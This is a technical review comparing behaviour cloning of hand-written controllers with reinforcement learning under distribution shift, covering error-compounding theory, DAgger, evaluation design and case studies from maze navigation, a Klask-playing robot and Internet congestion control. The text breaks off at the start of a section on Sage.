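# Behaviour Cloning from Heuristic Controllers versus Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shift

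## Copying a controller, training on reward, and the ways conditions change

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are two ways of producing a policy, which is a function from what an agent observes to what it does. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning in which a training algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match those a teacher took in the same situations. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions receive a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase it. Engineers use both methods for robots, cars, network software and game-playing programs. Most of these fields already had hand-written controllers, which are decision procedures whose rules people designed, such as a robot's motion planner, a rule for how fast a computer sends data, or a scripted game bot. A hand-written controller can be the teacher for behaviour cloning, and the resulting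 policy is its clone. It can also be the baseline that a policy trained on reward has to beat.

Good results under training conditions are not enough to decide which method to prefer, because those conditions rarely last. For example, a road may get wet, a load may get heavier, or a problem may get bigger. Such differences between training and use are called distribution shift. Clones and reward-trained policies can both fail under it, partly for different reasons.

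### A lane-keeping rule, its clone and a reward

Consider a car that has to stay in its lane. Its state at any moment is a pair of numbers: y, the distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and ψ, the angle in radians by which the car points away from the road's direction. Its action is a steering angle. An engineer might write

steering = −(0.1·y + 0.5·ψ)

When the car is half a metre to the right and pointing straight ahead, it steers 0.05 radians, about three degrees, to the left. The controller is not trained. The engineer chose 0.1 and 0.5 by trying them out on one car, probably on a dry road. The rule uses y and ψ directly, whereas a learned policy may get only an observation, such as a camera image, from which it must infer the state.

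To clone the rule, one lets it drive, records pairs of state s and action a, and fits a neural network with weights θ to the record. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, a paper on robot arms, write the standard loss as

L(θ) = Σ ‖π(s; θ) − a‖²

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs and π(s; θ) is the network's action. For a choice among separate options, such as which button to press, the usual loss is the log-loss, −Σ log π(a | s; θ), which is small when the network gives the teacher's choice a high probability.

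Reinforcement learning needs no record of the rule, but somebody has to write a reward r, for instance 1 for each time step that the car spends inside its lane and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

over drives of T steps. The expectation runs over drives that the policy itself makes. The cloning loss, by contrast, averages over states that the teacher visited, and a good deal of the theory below follows from that one difference.

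A mixed-objective policy trains on both signals, which can be combined in a single loss, −J(θ) + λ·L(θ), where the weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalises departing from the teacher. At λ = 0 only the reward remains, and a very large λ makes training almost the same as cloning. λ can also change during training. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) introduces ADVISOR, a method that adjusts the weights on the two signals as the policy trains.

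There are other ways to mix these methods. One can clone the controller first and then train the clone further on reward, so that the policy starts with competent driving instead of random steering. Offline reinforcement learning keeps the reward but learns only from logged data. One can also keep the rule and learn only a correction to it, steering = rule(s) + π(s; θ). *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) calls this last arrangement residual reinforcement learning and contrasts it with its own policy, which predicts the whole action.

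One reason to copy a controller is to shorten training. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that reinforcement learning often takes thousands or millions of steps of interaction, while cloning learns from a supervised signal and trains faster. They add that a clone is not generally meant to outperform its teacher.

### How small copying errors add up

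Once a clone drives by itself, its own actions decide which states come next, and a slight steering error can carry the car to a place where the rule never took it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose that the clone disagrees with the teacher with probability ε at an average step of the teacher's own drives, and that no single step costs more than 1. Then over T steps

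cost(clone) ≤ cost(teacher) + εT²

If the clone and the teacher start in the same state and face the same random events, their drives are identical until the clone first chooses a different action. The chance that this happens at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate in the states that the teacher reaches at step t. From then on the recorded data no longer constrain the clone, and in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all t. Each bracket is at most T and the εₜ add up to εT, so the sum is at most εT². If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half that bound.

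Suppose a clone steers ten times a second and disagrees with the rule once in 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive has 600 steps. If each error ruined only one step, the expected damage would be 0.06 steps. The bound allows 36, and the version with equal error rates allows 18. The 18 reflects that roughly one drive in seventeen contains an error and, in the worst case, every step from the error onwards is ruined. For a two-minute drive, the 0.06 doubles to 0.12, but the 36 quadruples to 144.

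These are upper limits, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight. They quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output, so one error makes the later outputs wrong until a second error flips them back. With the numbers above, the formula they quote gives about 17 mistakes in 600 steps.

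Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher drives first and a clone trains on the record. Then the clone drives, and in every state that it reaches the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there. These new pairs join the old ones, a new clone trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. At the end one keeps the clone that does best in validation. The bound becomes

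cost(clone) ≤ cost(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from having the teacher take over for the last step of the clone's drive, then for the last two steps, and so on back to the start. Each of these T replacements changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the clone disagrees with the teacher at that step, which is now measured over the states the clone itself visits.

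If the steering rule can repair any single error within two seconds, u is 20 steps and the main term for the one-minute drive falls from 36 to 1.2. On a cliff road without a barrier, u can be as large as T, which removes the advantage. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is now the error that the best available policy makes on all the states that successive clones reached. Those states are harder to fit than the ones in the teacher's drives.

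Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., using as the teacher a near-optimal planner that reads the game's internal state and simulates the exact result of each move. The student got features of the current screen and a few past ones. Stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and DAgger's clones covered about 3,000 units after 20 rounds. Plain cloning stagnated at a much lower distance however much data the planner supplied. Its Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumps well before reaching one and so its data contained no examples of getting free. In a racing game with a human teacher, extra laps did not help the plain clone either, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track.

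### When the length of the task matters less, and when more

The εT² bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how good a clone becomes from n demonstrations, and reached a milder result. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it. The log-loss summed over a demonstration measures how improbable the teacher's entire sequence of actions is under the policy. Minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation of complete drives, and the error in complete drives shrinks in proportion to log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a deterministic teacher, the lost reward is then of order R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward possible in one episode.

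The formula no longer contains T. If an episode either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the loss is no greater for a long task than for a short one. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, so for fixed n the error rate per step falls to about log|Π|/(nT), and substituting this into εT² gives T·log|Π|/n, the same linear growth. The result requires that the teacher be among the candidate policies and that |Π| not grow with T. The second condition holds when one network is used for all time steps.

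It also needs actions that a clone can match exactly. A network can press the same button as its teacher in nearly every state, but its steering angle will always be slightly off, so the probability of disagreement is 1 and the bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning can actually fail in this setting. It constructs systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, with smooth, deterministic teachers, in which any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor exponential in T. In the proof, the learner has too little data to tell which of two possible systems it faces, each with its own teacher, and copying the teacher well in one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing is safe in both, and in the simulations zero steering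 and even random steering ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

The theorem restricts the policy's form and the data but not the training algorithm, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations. Plain cloning does work if the teacher's demonstrations stabilise the system and spread widely enough over the possible states. Less simple policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once (action chunking), also worked on the constructed example. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the impossibility result as its reason for changing the policy's output and the data collection rather than the learning procedure.

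Chunking can greatly reduce error growth. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), an error can grow as 2^T over T steps for an ordinary clone, and as (k + 1)^(T/k) for one that fits its teacher well over chunks of k actions. Ignoring constants, that is about a million versus 3,125 for 20 steps and chunks of four. But a policy that merely acts on an older observation achieves the same reduction, so the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions.

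### Shift from within and shift from outside

So far the car has driven on the same road as its teacher, and its own actions led it into unfamiliar states. This is called self-induced shift. Imposed shift is a change from outside the policy, in the environment, the inputs or the task. A hand-written rule reacts differently to each kind of imposed shift, so it helps to treat them separately.

| What changes | Example for the car | Effect on the hand-written rule |
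|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Night, or new road paint | None, as long as the rule still gets correct values of y and ψ |
| Starting state | The car begins 1.5 metres from the centre | The formula still applies, perhaps outside the range in which the engineer tried it |
| Dynamics | Ice, or a heavier car | The formula stays the same but its two constants may now be wrong |
| Task or instruction | "Take the next exit" | The rule contains nothing about exits |
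| Problem size | Forty cars nearby where there were four | This rule ignores traffic; a planner that searches through the other cars' moves would slow down |

Real changes do not always fit a single category in the table. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that the task, the environment and the robot's body can all change together, which makes it hard to tell what a policy has to adapt to.

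An imposed change can also set off a self-induced one. Mehta and colleagues separate the two in a robot that plays air hockey. A puck at a new speed or angle is a change in the environment. The robot answers with a slightly wrong movement, its paddle ends up where no demonstration put it, and the next action is worse. They model the two deviations as one coupled system. If the environment's deviation never exceeds δ, the paddle's deviation after time t is at most

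(‖A₂‖·δ / ‖A₁‖)·(e^(‖A₁‖t) − 1)

once the effect of the paddle's starting position has died away. A₁ describes how the paddle's own deviation feeds back on itself, and A₂ how strongly the policy's response to the puck moves the paddle. Their training method adds a penalty to the cloning loss, which pushes A₁ towards stability and A₂ towards zero. The remedy has a natural limit, since a paddle with A₂ at exactly zero ignores the puck. It also relies on δ being small, which means that the new environment must resemble the old one.

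Without that assumption, the compounding-error theory gives no useful guarantee. The ε in its bounds is an error rate in states that arise under the training dynamics. On ice the rate can be anything up to 1, and with ε = 1 the bound exceeds the highest possible cost. More demonstrations on dry roads do not help, because two candidate policies may agree in every state that a dry road produces and still disagree on ice, and no amount of dry-road data will show which of them matches the teacher. DAgger has the same limitation because it collects the clone's mistakes in the training environment.

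Reinforcement learning's objective J is also an expectation over drives under training conditions. During training, a reward-trained policy encounters the states its own mistakes lead to and can learn to recover from them. This gives it an advantage over plain cloning in handling self-induced shift, which is separate from a change in conditions such as ice. If a clone's performance drops more than a reward-trained policy's on a long icy course, the cause may be the clone's own errors rather than the ice, so the comparison must be designed to separate the two.

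### What a policy can guarantee if it may stop

Unless the change in dynamics is limited in some way, no policy that must always act can have a useful guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) shows that a guarantee becomes possible if the policy may stop, for example by handing control back to the driver. The paper assumes access to demonstrations from the training environment that include actions, and to recordings of the same teacher in the new environment that show the states but not the actions. Dashcam footage from another city would be an example of such recordings, since it shows where good drivers went but not their steering commands.

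Their selective policy must be complete, meaning that it rarely stops in the training environment, and sound, meaning that in the new environment its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the teacher's over the same stretch. It needs both properties because it could achieve soundness by always stopping, which would be useless, or completeness by never stopping, which would be unsafe.

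For deterministic policies, the algorithm is SeqRejectron. It collects all candidate policies that reproduce every demonstrated action and picks one to drive. From the rest it selects a small group of validators, using the unlabelled recordings to find policies that would act differently from the chosen one in time to stop it. The chosen policy then drives until any validator would act differently, and stops there. If late stops are allowed in a fraction ρ of the recordings, about 1/ρ validators are enough, however long the task and however many candidates there are. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the stopping rate in training and the excess cost, as a share of the maximum, both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n).

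Because the constants in the theorem are large, it takes almost 10,000 demonstrations to hold the stopping rate to 10% with 1,000 candidate policies, a 5% chance that the guarantee fails and a tolerance of 0.1 for late stopping. The experiments used only 30 demonstrations and approximated the exact algorithm. In these tests the teacher took over whenever the clone stopped, and Goel and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the clone's score and the teacher's this recovered. The takeovers recovered 99.8% of the gap with a pendulum 40% heavier than in training; 98%, 89% and 61% in harder modes of three Atari games; and 51% for a simulated two-legged walker with its motors at 40% of their former torque. The same stopping rules interrupted between 1.6% and 6.2% of episodes in the training environment.

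The teacher itself earned much of the recovered score. The experiment tests when to hand control to the teacher, and handing over in a random share of episodes did far worse. Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four environments, a random committee and a simple vote among many clones did about as well.

The method is weakest when a change makes the clone go wrong in states that look familiar from training. After a single shove at the start of the walker's episode, it recovered none of the lost performance because the later states resembled those in training. The method also depends on conditions that often won't hold outside a laboratory. Someone must have already recorded the teacher in the new environment, the policy may stop in nearly every episode there, and the handover figures assume a teacher who can step in at any time for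 free.

Soundness also compares the policy with its teacher rather than measuring success at the task. In the experiments, the teacher was a policy that Goel and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning in both environments, so it performed well in the new one. Someone who returns control to a lane-keeping formula on ice can't assume that the formula will work well there.

### What changes when the teacher is a program

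Much of the theory refers to an "expert" without specifying whether it is a person or a program, but the difference matters for nearly every result above. A program can label as many states as computing time allows, including the awkward ones that DAgger collects. In a simulator, one can also start it anywhere, which makes it easy to get the widely spread data that Simchowitz and colleagues call for. If it always starts from the same place, it will produce only a narrow band of nearly identical drives.

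Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that algorithmic teachers are often slow, need a lot of memory and are tied to particular problem instances. They see this as a reason to clone the teachers, since a network runs quickly and may cope with problems far larger than the teacher could handle. Scaling up in this way is plausible where large problems resemble small ones in structure, but it has to be checked case by case.

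Many hand-written controllers are deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same action. Sriraman and colleagues study a teacher whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the student is still scored against the noise-free teacher. If the student learns only from recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the task length T once η is larger than about 1/T. One intuition is that with 5% noise and 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 170 is free of noise throughout. If the student can query the noisy teacher in the states it visits, the number grows only polynomially. A deterministic controller avoids this problem, but a motion planner that samples its paths at random may not.

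A teacher may also have privileged information, meaning facts the student may not see, such as exact positions in a simulator. This information makes the teacher excellent at the task but sometimes impossible to copy. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* gives an example with several doors, one of which hides a reward of 2. The teacher knows which door it is and opens it at once. A student without that knowledge sees identical situations with different correct answers, so the best it can do by imitation is reproduce the teacher's average behaviour, which here means opening doors at random. Neither more data of the same kind nor DAgger will help, because the labels are already correct and the student cannot see what they depend on. Reward training can help, because the reward reflects how the student's own choices turned out given what it can see. ADVISOR adjusts its weights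 for this case.

*RAIL* (2026) instead trains the teacher by reinforcement learning, using only information that the student can recover. This is possible when the teacher is itself a network, but a finished motion planner cannot be retrained this way. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that any student that cannot match its teacher will make some mistakes, so it needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

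The remaining difference is that a hand-written controller's rules may stop working when conditions change. On ice, the constants 0.1 and 0.5 may make the car swing from side to side. A perfect clone would swing too, and DAgger, run on the ice, would keep collecting labels from a rule that no longer steers well. A reward-trained policy could learn to steer more gently, provided that its training included ice. The clone's score on ice therefore means little unless it is compared with the original rule's score on the same ice.

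## How tests of changed conditions are built

A test of whether ice harms a clone more than a reward-trained policy needs at least eight scores, one on dry road and one on ice for each of the following: the hand-written controller, its clone, a reward-trained policy and a mixed-objective policy. The controller's scores show how much ice hurts the rules being cloned, and the mixed-objective policy's scores show whether adding a reward corrects the errors of cloning alone. None of the experiments in this section includes all eight scores, which limits what each can explain.

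### Splitting a clone's loss

Suppose that three of the policies have the following success rates. The numbers are invented.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Original | Changed | Fall in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 60% | 30 | −33% |
| Clone | 85% | 40% | 45 | −53% |
| Reward-trained policy | 80% | 56% | 24 | −30% |

The relative drop is the changed score minus the original score, divided by the original score. For the clone that is (40 − 85)/85, or −53%.

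The clone was 5 points behind its teacher before the change and 20 points behind afterwards, so its fall has two parts:

clone's fall = teacher's fall + growth of the gap between them

45 = 30 + (20 − 5)

A perfect copy of the teacher would also have lost the 30 points, so better cloning cannot recover them. The clone lost the other 15 because it copied the teacher imperfectly. They may come from small errors that compound, from errors in locating the lane from camera images at night, or from the clone never having learned what the teacher does in such states. One way to narrow this down is to let the teacher drive on the ice and check which action the clone would have chosen in every state the teacher reaches. If the clone would have chosen the teacher's actions but fails when it drives by itself, the likely cause is self-induced shift.

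The split is only arithmetic, and it can also be calculated from proportional losses. The teacher kept two thirds of its score. If the clone had done the same, it would have scored 56.7%, making the shared loss 28.3 points and the copying loss 16.7 points. The copying loss is negative if the clone loses less than its teacher.

The ranking depends on the measure. The teacher has the best score under changed conditions, but the reward-trained policy has the smallest relative drop, and the clone beats the reward-trained policy under the original conditions. The teacher's failure rate rises from 10% to 40% and the clone's from 15% to 60%, so both quadruple, and by this measure the clone is no more fragile than the teacher. For someone who has to drive on ice, the score on ice matters most. Relative drop can make a policy with a low initial score look robust, since a policy that succeeds 10% of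 the time in both conditions has a relative drop of zero.

Measuring these differences reliably also takes a lot of data. If each score came from 100 independent drives, the standard error of the 15-point copying loss would be about 8 points, and its 95% interval would include zero. With 400 drives per score, the standard error would be about 4 points. These standard errors only account for random variation between drives. Retraining the same method with another random seed can give a different policy, so the test also needs several training runs.

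### What has to match

The most obvious thing to match is the input. If the steering rule reads the exact lane position while the clone gets a camera image, the gap in their performance includes the effect of having to estimate that position from the image. The clone and the reward-trained policy should at least have the same inputs. A second clone, given the steering rule's inputs, would show how much performance is lost by using the camera.

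*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot-arm policies that worked from camera images. One copied a teacher that could read exact object positions from the simulator, and the other learned from reward. Both had the same network and 150 GPU-hours of training. Under training conditions their success rates were similar, with the reward-trained policy's about 9% higher in relative terms. When the researchers changed object weights and sizes, starting positions and the camera view, or pushed the gripper, the copy lost about 42% of its success rate and the reward-trained policy lost about 14%.

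This is fairly strong evidence, partly because the copy was trained DAgger-style rather than by plain cloning, so a lack of practice recovering from its own mistakes doesn't easily explain the result. But the breakdown by type of shift covers only the two camera policies and leaves out the teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the 42% a perfect copy would also have lost. The teacher was also a learned policy, so the result does not directly answer the question about hand-written controllers.

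Network size and training budget are harder to match fairly than they look. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives six reinforcement learning algorithms the same network size and 50,000 training steps each, and notes that this is short for some of them. An equal budget can therefore leave one method undertrained, so it helps to report how each score was changing when training stopped.

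The variety of training conditions matters too, because a clone trained on one road and a reward-trained policy trained on a thousand differ in more than their training signal. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares three ways of training a robot policy, all of which gave similar success rates under familiar conditions. With new objects and new starting poses, the policy cloned from real demonstrations alone did much worse. Adding simulated data to the cloning made it more robust, and reinforcement learning in the simulator gave the smallest drops. Without the policy cloned from both real and simulated data, readers would have credited the reward with the whole improvement.

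The comparison must also be fair to the hand-written controller. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that adds or removes copies of an online service to keep its processors about 70% busy. Apart from one learned controller that saved money by always running a single copy, the rule was the cheapest on all six traffic patterns. On traffic with sudden bursts, a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, broke the service's limits on delays and errors 13.7 times on average, against 30 for the rule, but cost 24% more. Which controller is better therefore again depends on the measure. A target below 70% would make the rule run more copies, which would cost more and probably reduce violations. A fairer test of the PPO policy would lower the target until the rule cost as much as the policy, and then compare their violations.

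Comparisons across papers usually fail on several of these points. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) cite roughly 60% success for reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 34% for behaviour cloning from a different paper. They attribute the difference to the ability to explore and recover. They may well be right, but the two numbers can't establish this because separate papers may use different tasks, data, networks or budgets.

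### Four ways to change the conditions

Researchers can generate many environments, set some aside before training, and test the policy on these **held-out environments**. They might hold out random levels of a game or whole towns in a driving simulator. They also need a separate validation set for choosing settings, because repeated tuning against the test set would gradually fit the policy to it. This design can expose a policy that has memorised its training environments, but it is less good at explaining a failure, since many things differ at once. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a generator controlled only by a random seed does not let researchers test specific kinds of change without a lot of extra work. Held-out environments also can't test conditions that the generator never produces, such as ice.

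In a **one-factor-at-a-time test**, researchers record a baseline, change a single factor, restore it and move on to the next. Robot studies may group the factors into vision, semantics and execution. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes such a test inside a video-generating model. The model predicted that distracting objects would hurt one policy least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The generated videos also suggested that the policy sometimes failed with new objects because it went for more familiar ones, such as a banana when it had to pick up a pink brush.

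Testing one factor at a time can't show how factors combine. A car may handle ice or a heavy load alone but not both at once. The results may also hold only near the chosen baseline. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that adding demonstrations for some combinations of factors did not improve performance on most combinations and could worsen it elsewhere.

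**Values beyond the training range.** In the survey's example, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, while a test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training range. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect an ordinary policy to generalise correctly to unseen values.

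Testing several sizes of shift is more informative than testing one extreme, because it shows where performance starts to fall. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) moves an object by 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. Each step also turns the object by a larger angle, so the test changes both position and orientation. A hand-written teacher has no training data, so the comparable range for it is the conditions the engineer tuned it for. That range may include values that are new to the clone.

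Some tests use an algorithm to search for the changes that hurt a policy most, rather than having researchers choose the changes themselves. CCLab, for example, includes an adversarial search over network conditions. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained adversaries that slightly distort what a simulated robot observes. They ran 432 adversary settings against policies from six training methods and identified the most damaging 5% for each. These sets overlapped little. Each policy therefore needs its own search, because a search tuned against one policy may miss another's weak points and make it look robust.

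The choice of average also matters. In a comparison of five policies, one that failed catastrophically under some attacks ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never failed catastrophically. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attacks. On a simulated running robot, the method with the highest undisturbed score fell from about 5,670 to −89 under the strongest attack against it, while their own method fell from about 4,780 to 4,110.

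A search for conditions that make a controller fail can prove that such conditions exist, but finding none proves little. The search doesn't measure how often these conditions occur in practice, and it can also find conditions in which no controller could succeed. A comparison between a clone and its teacher should therefore test both in the worst cases found for each. If the teacher does well where the clone fails, the failure is specific to the clone.

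### Labyrinth: new walls for a copied path-finder

Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth to keep training and test environments verifiably separate. An agent moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls, from a start tile to a goal. The program stores each labyrinth as a graph, with tiles as nodes and open passages as edges. It computes a short identifier, called a hash, from each graph and uses it to reject any structure already in the training, validation or test set. The main experiment has 100 labyrinths of 5×5 tiles in each set.

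The teacher is a path-finding program that returns the shortest route. It can solve any maze, so its success rate is 100% on every wall layout. Any drop in a clone's success rate on new layouts therefore comes from the copying.

The students see an image of the whole labyrinth. Six methods trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Besides cloning and DAgger, they were GAIL, which rewards a policy for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the teacher's; SQIL, which runs reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for the teacher's actions; and BCO and IUPE, which learn from recordings without actions. Methods that practise in the environment could do so only in the training labyrinths, which keeps the variety equal. The success rates were:

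| Method | Training walls | Validation walls | Test walls | Training walls, new start | Training walls, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

DAgger did better than cloning on the training walls but, as expected, hardly better on new ones. The last column has zeros even though the walls there had appeared in training. In the recordings, the start was always at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, so most correct moves were up or right. A policy could learn to favour those moves without learning to use the goal's position.

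The clone's low test scores partly reflect unfinished training, though, since it solved only 37% of its own training labyrinths. After 10,000 passes it solved all of them, along with 41% of the validation set and 34% of the test set. With ResNet-18, a deeper network, it solved 100% of the training set, 56% of the validation set and 53% of the test set. Longer training and the deeper network together raised the clone's test score from 2% to 53%, a far larger change than any choice among the six methods made in the original comparison. Gavenski and Rodrigues still doubt that the improved clone had learned to navigate, since it failed on nearly half of the new labyrinths.

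Labyrinths with different walls can still have the same solution. A 3×3 grid has only six routes between opposite corners that go only up and right, compared with 70 in a 5×5 grid. Many small test labyrinths must therefore share a route with a training labyrinth, and in the 3×3 version the clone solved 66% of the test set. That set has only 32 labyrinths, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points. In the 4×4 version, IUPE solved 68% of the test labyrinths but only 50% of the training labyrinths, which suggests that the sets also differ in difficulty.

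Labyrinth measures copying loss unusually cleanly, but the experiment has no policy trained on the reward for reaching the goal, so it can't show whether such a policy, trained on the same 100 labyrinths, would do better on new wall layouts.

### KlaskTron-IL: a clone and its teacher leave the simulator

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, compared a clone with a reward-trained policy and moved both from simulation to a real machine. The policies play Klask, a game in which two players move pegs with magnets under a small board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal.

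The teacher was a policy trained with PPO rather than a hand-written controller, so it is also the reward-trained policy in the comparison. In later sections, where a clone of a hand-written rule is compared with a reward-trained policy, the two differ both in how they learned and in the behaviour they were meant to learn. Here the clone was trained to reproduce the reward-trained policy itself, so a difference between them points to the copying. The experiment can't show what happens when the teacher's rules are rigid or badly tuned.

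In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) trained the teacher by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They gave it extra rewards for useful positions and ball movement, and gradually reduced these rewards during training. Policies trained in a simulator with idealised motors failed on the real machine, even when training randomly varied the physics. Transfer worked once they replaced the idealised motors with a network fitted to recordings of the real ones. The resulting player still won only one game out of ten against a recreational human.

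Sohm and colleagues trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million time steps of the teacher's play. More data made the clones better at predicting the teacher's actions on unseen recordings, raising the share of variation explained from 44% to 67%. In simulated games, however, the clones stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the teacher at every data size. That pattern is consistent with compounding errors, but all of the clones used the same small network (two layers of 64 units), and Labyrinth gives some reason to try a larger one before blaming behaviour cloning itself.

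They also trained mixed-objective policies by starting PPO from a clone instead of from random behaviour. When goals were the only reward, the player's peg fell into its own goal in 13% of episodes with a cloned start, compared with 34% with a random start. Much of that difference came from two of the five randomly started runs. Episodes were also longer with a cloned start, and this was the only statistically clear difference. With a more detailed reward, starting from a clone had no detectable effect. These policies could command speeds up to five times the teacher's limit, which is outside the range of the motor recordings, and none of them played on the real machine, so they have no score under changed conditions.

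For the hardware test, the clone trained on 5 million steps and its teacher each played a session against the same person, with the same inputs and speed limit and no further training. The two sessions lasted 7.3 minutes in total. Sohm and colleagues measured how far each policy's behaviour shifted by comparing its distances, angles and commanded speeds in simulation with those on the machine. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values in one distribution would have to move to match the other, and divided it by the range of each quantity. The clone's shift was 0.05 and the teacher's was 0.15.

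The clone transferred better by this measure, but it was not the better player. It engaged the ball 31% less often than the teacher and was slower to return after losing contact. The slowest tenth of its returns took at least 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the teacher. A policy that does less has less behaviour to shift, and one that stood still both in simulation and on the real machine would score close to zero. The move to the real machine also replaced a simulated opponent with a human, so the shift reflects more than the change in physics. The real pegs moved at about half their simulated speed for the same command, which affected both policies but may have handicapped whichever relied more on fast movement to a greater degree. Sohm and colleagues did not report goals from the two sessions, so the relative drop in playing strength cannot be calculated and the clone's loss cannot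 be split into parts.

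## Internet congestion control: thirteen hand-written rules, their clones and reward-trained rivals

A computer sending a file over the Internet has no direct information about how fast the path can carry the data. The slowest link on the path, the bottleneck, limits the speed, and its spare capacity changes as other traffic comes and goes. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills the buffer in front of the bottleneck until the router drops packets. Congestion control is the software on the sending computer that controls how much it sends. Engineers have been writing rules for it for about forty years, so there are many existing controllers to clone.

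### What a sender measures and what it adjusts

The receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive. The sender uses these acknowledgements to work out the round-trip time, the delivery rate and the share of packets lost. It then adjusts the congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets it may have in transit.

A bottleneck link of 24 megabits per second (Mbps), with a round trip of 40 milliseconds when no packets are waiting, carries 120 kilobytes, or 80 packets of 1,500 bytes, in one round trip. Engineers call this amount the bandwidth-delay product. With a window of 40 packets, the sender uses half the link's capacity. With 80, it uses all of it and no queue forms. With 120, it still delivers 24 Mbps, but 40 packets sit in the buffer and the round trip takes 60 ms. If the buffer has room for 80 packets, losses begin when the window passes 160.

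Cubic, the default rule on Linux, Windows and macOS, treats packet loss as the sign of congestion. At a window of 120 no packets have been lost, so Cubic keeps growing the window until the buffer overflows, then cuts it and starts growing it again. Vegas, a rule from 1994, compares the throughput expected on an empty path with the actual throughput. At a window of 120 the difference indicates that packets are queuing, so Vegas shrinks the window, whereas Cubic grows it in response to the same measurements.

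Whether Vegas or Cubic performs better depends on what else is using the link. Alone on a link, Vegas gets good throughput with little delay. When it shares the link with Cubic, Cubic fills the buffer, Vegas slows down in response to the delay, and Cubic takes the freed capacity. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, compared seven hand-written rules in both situations and counted a win whenever a rule scored within 10% of the best. Vegas won 38.6% of the time when alone and 0.6% when competing with Cubic, while Cubic won 16.6% when alone and 67% when competing with another Cubic flow. Cubic's 67% is partly due to the test's design, which rewards an even split with a Cubic flow, since two copies of the same rule tend to share evenly.

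### How Sage learns from logs

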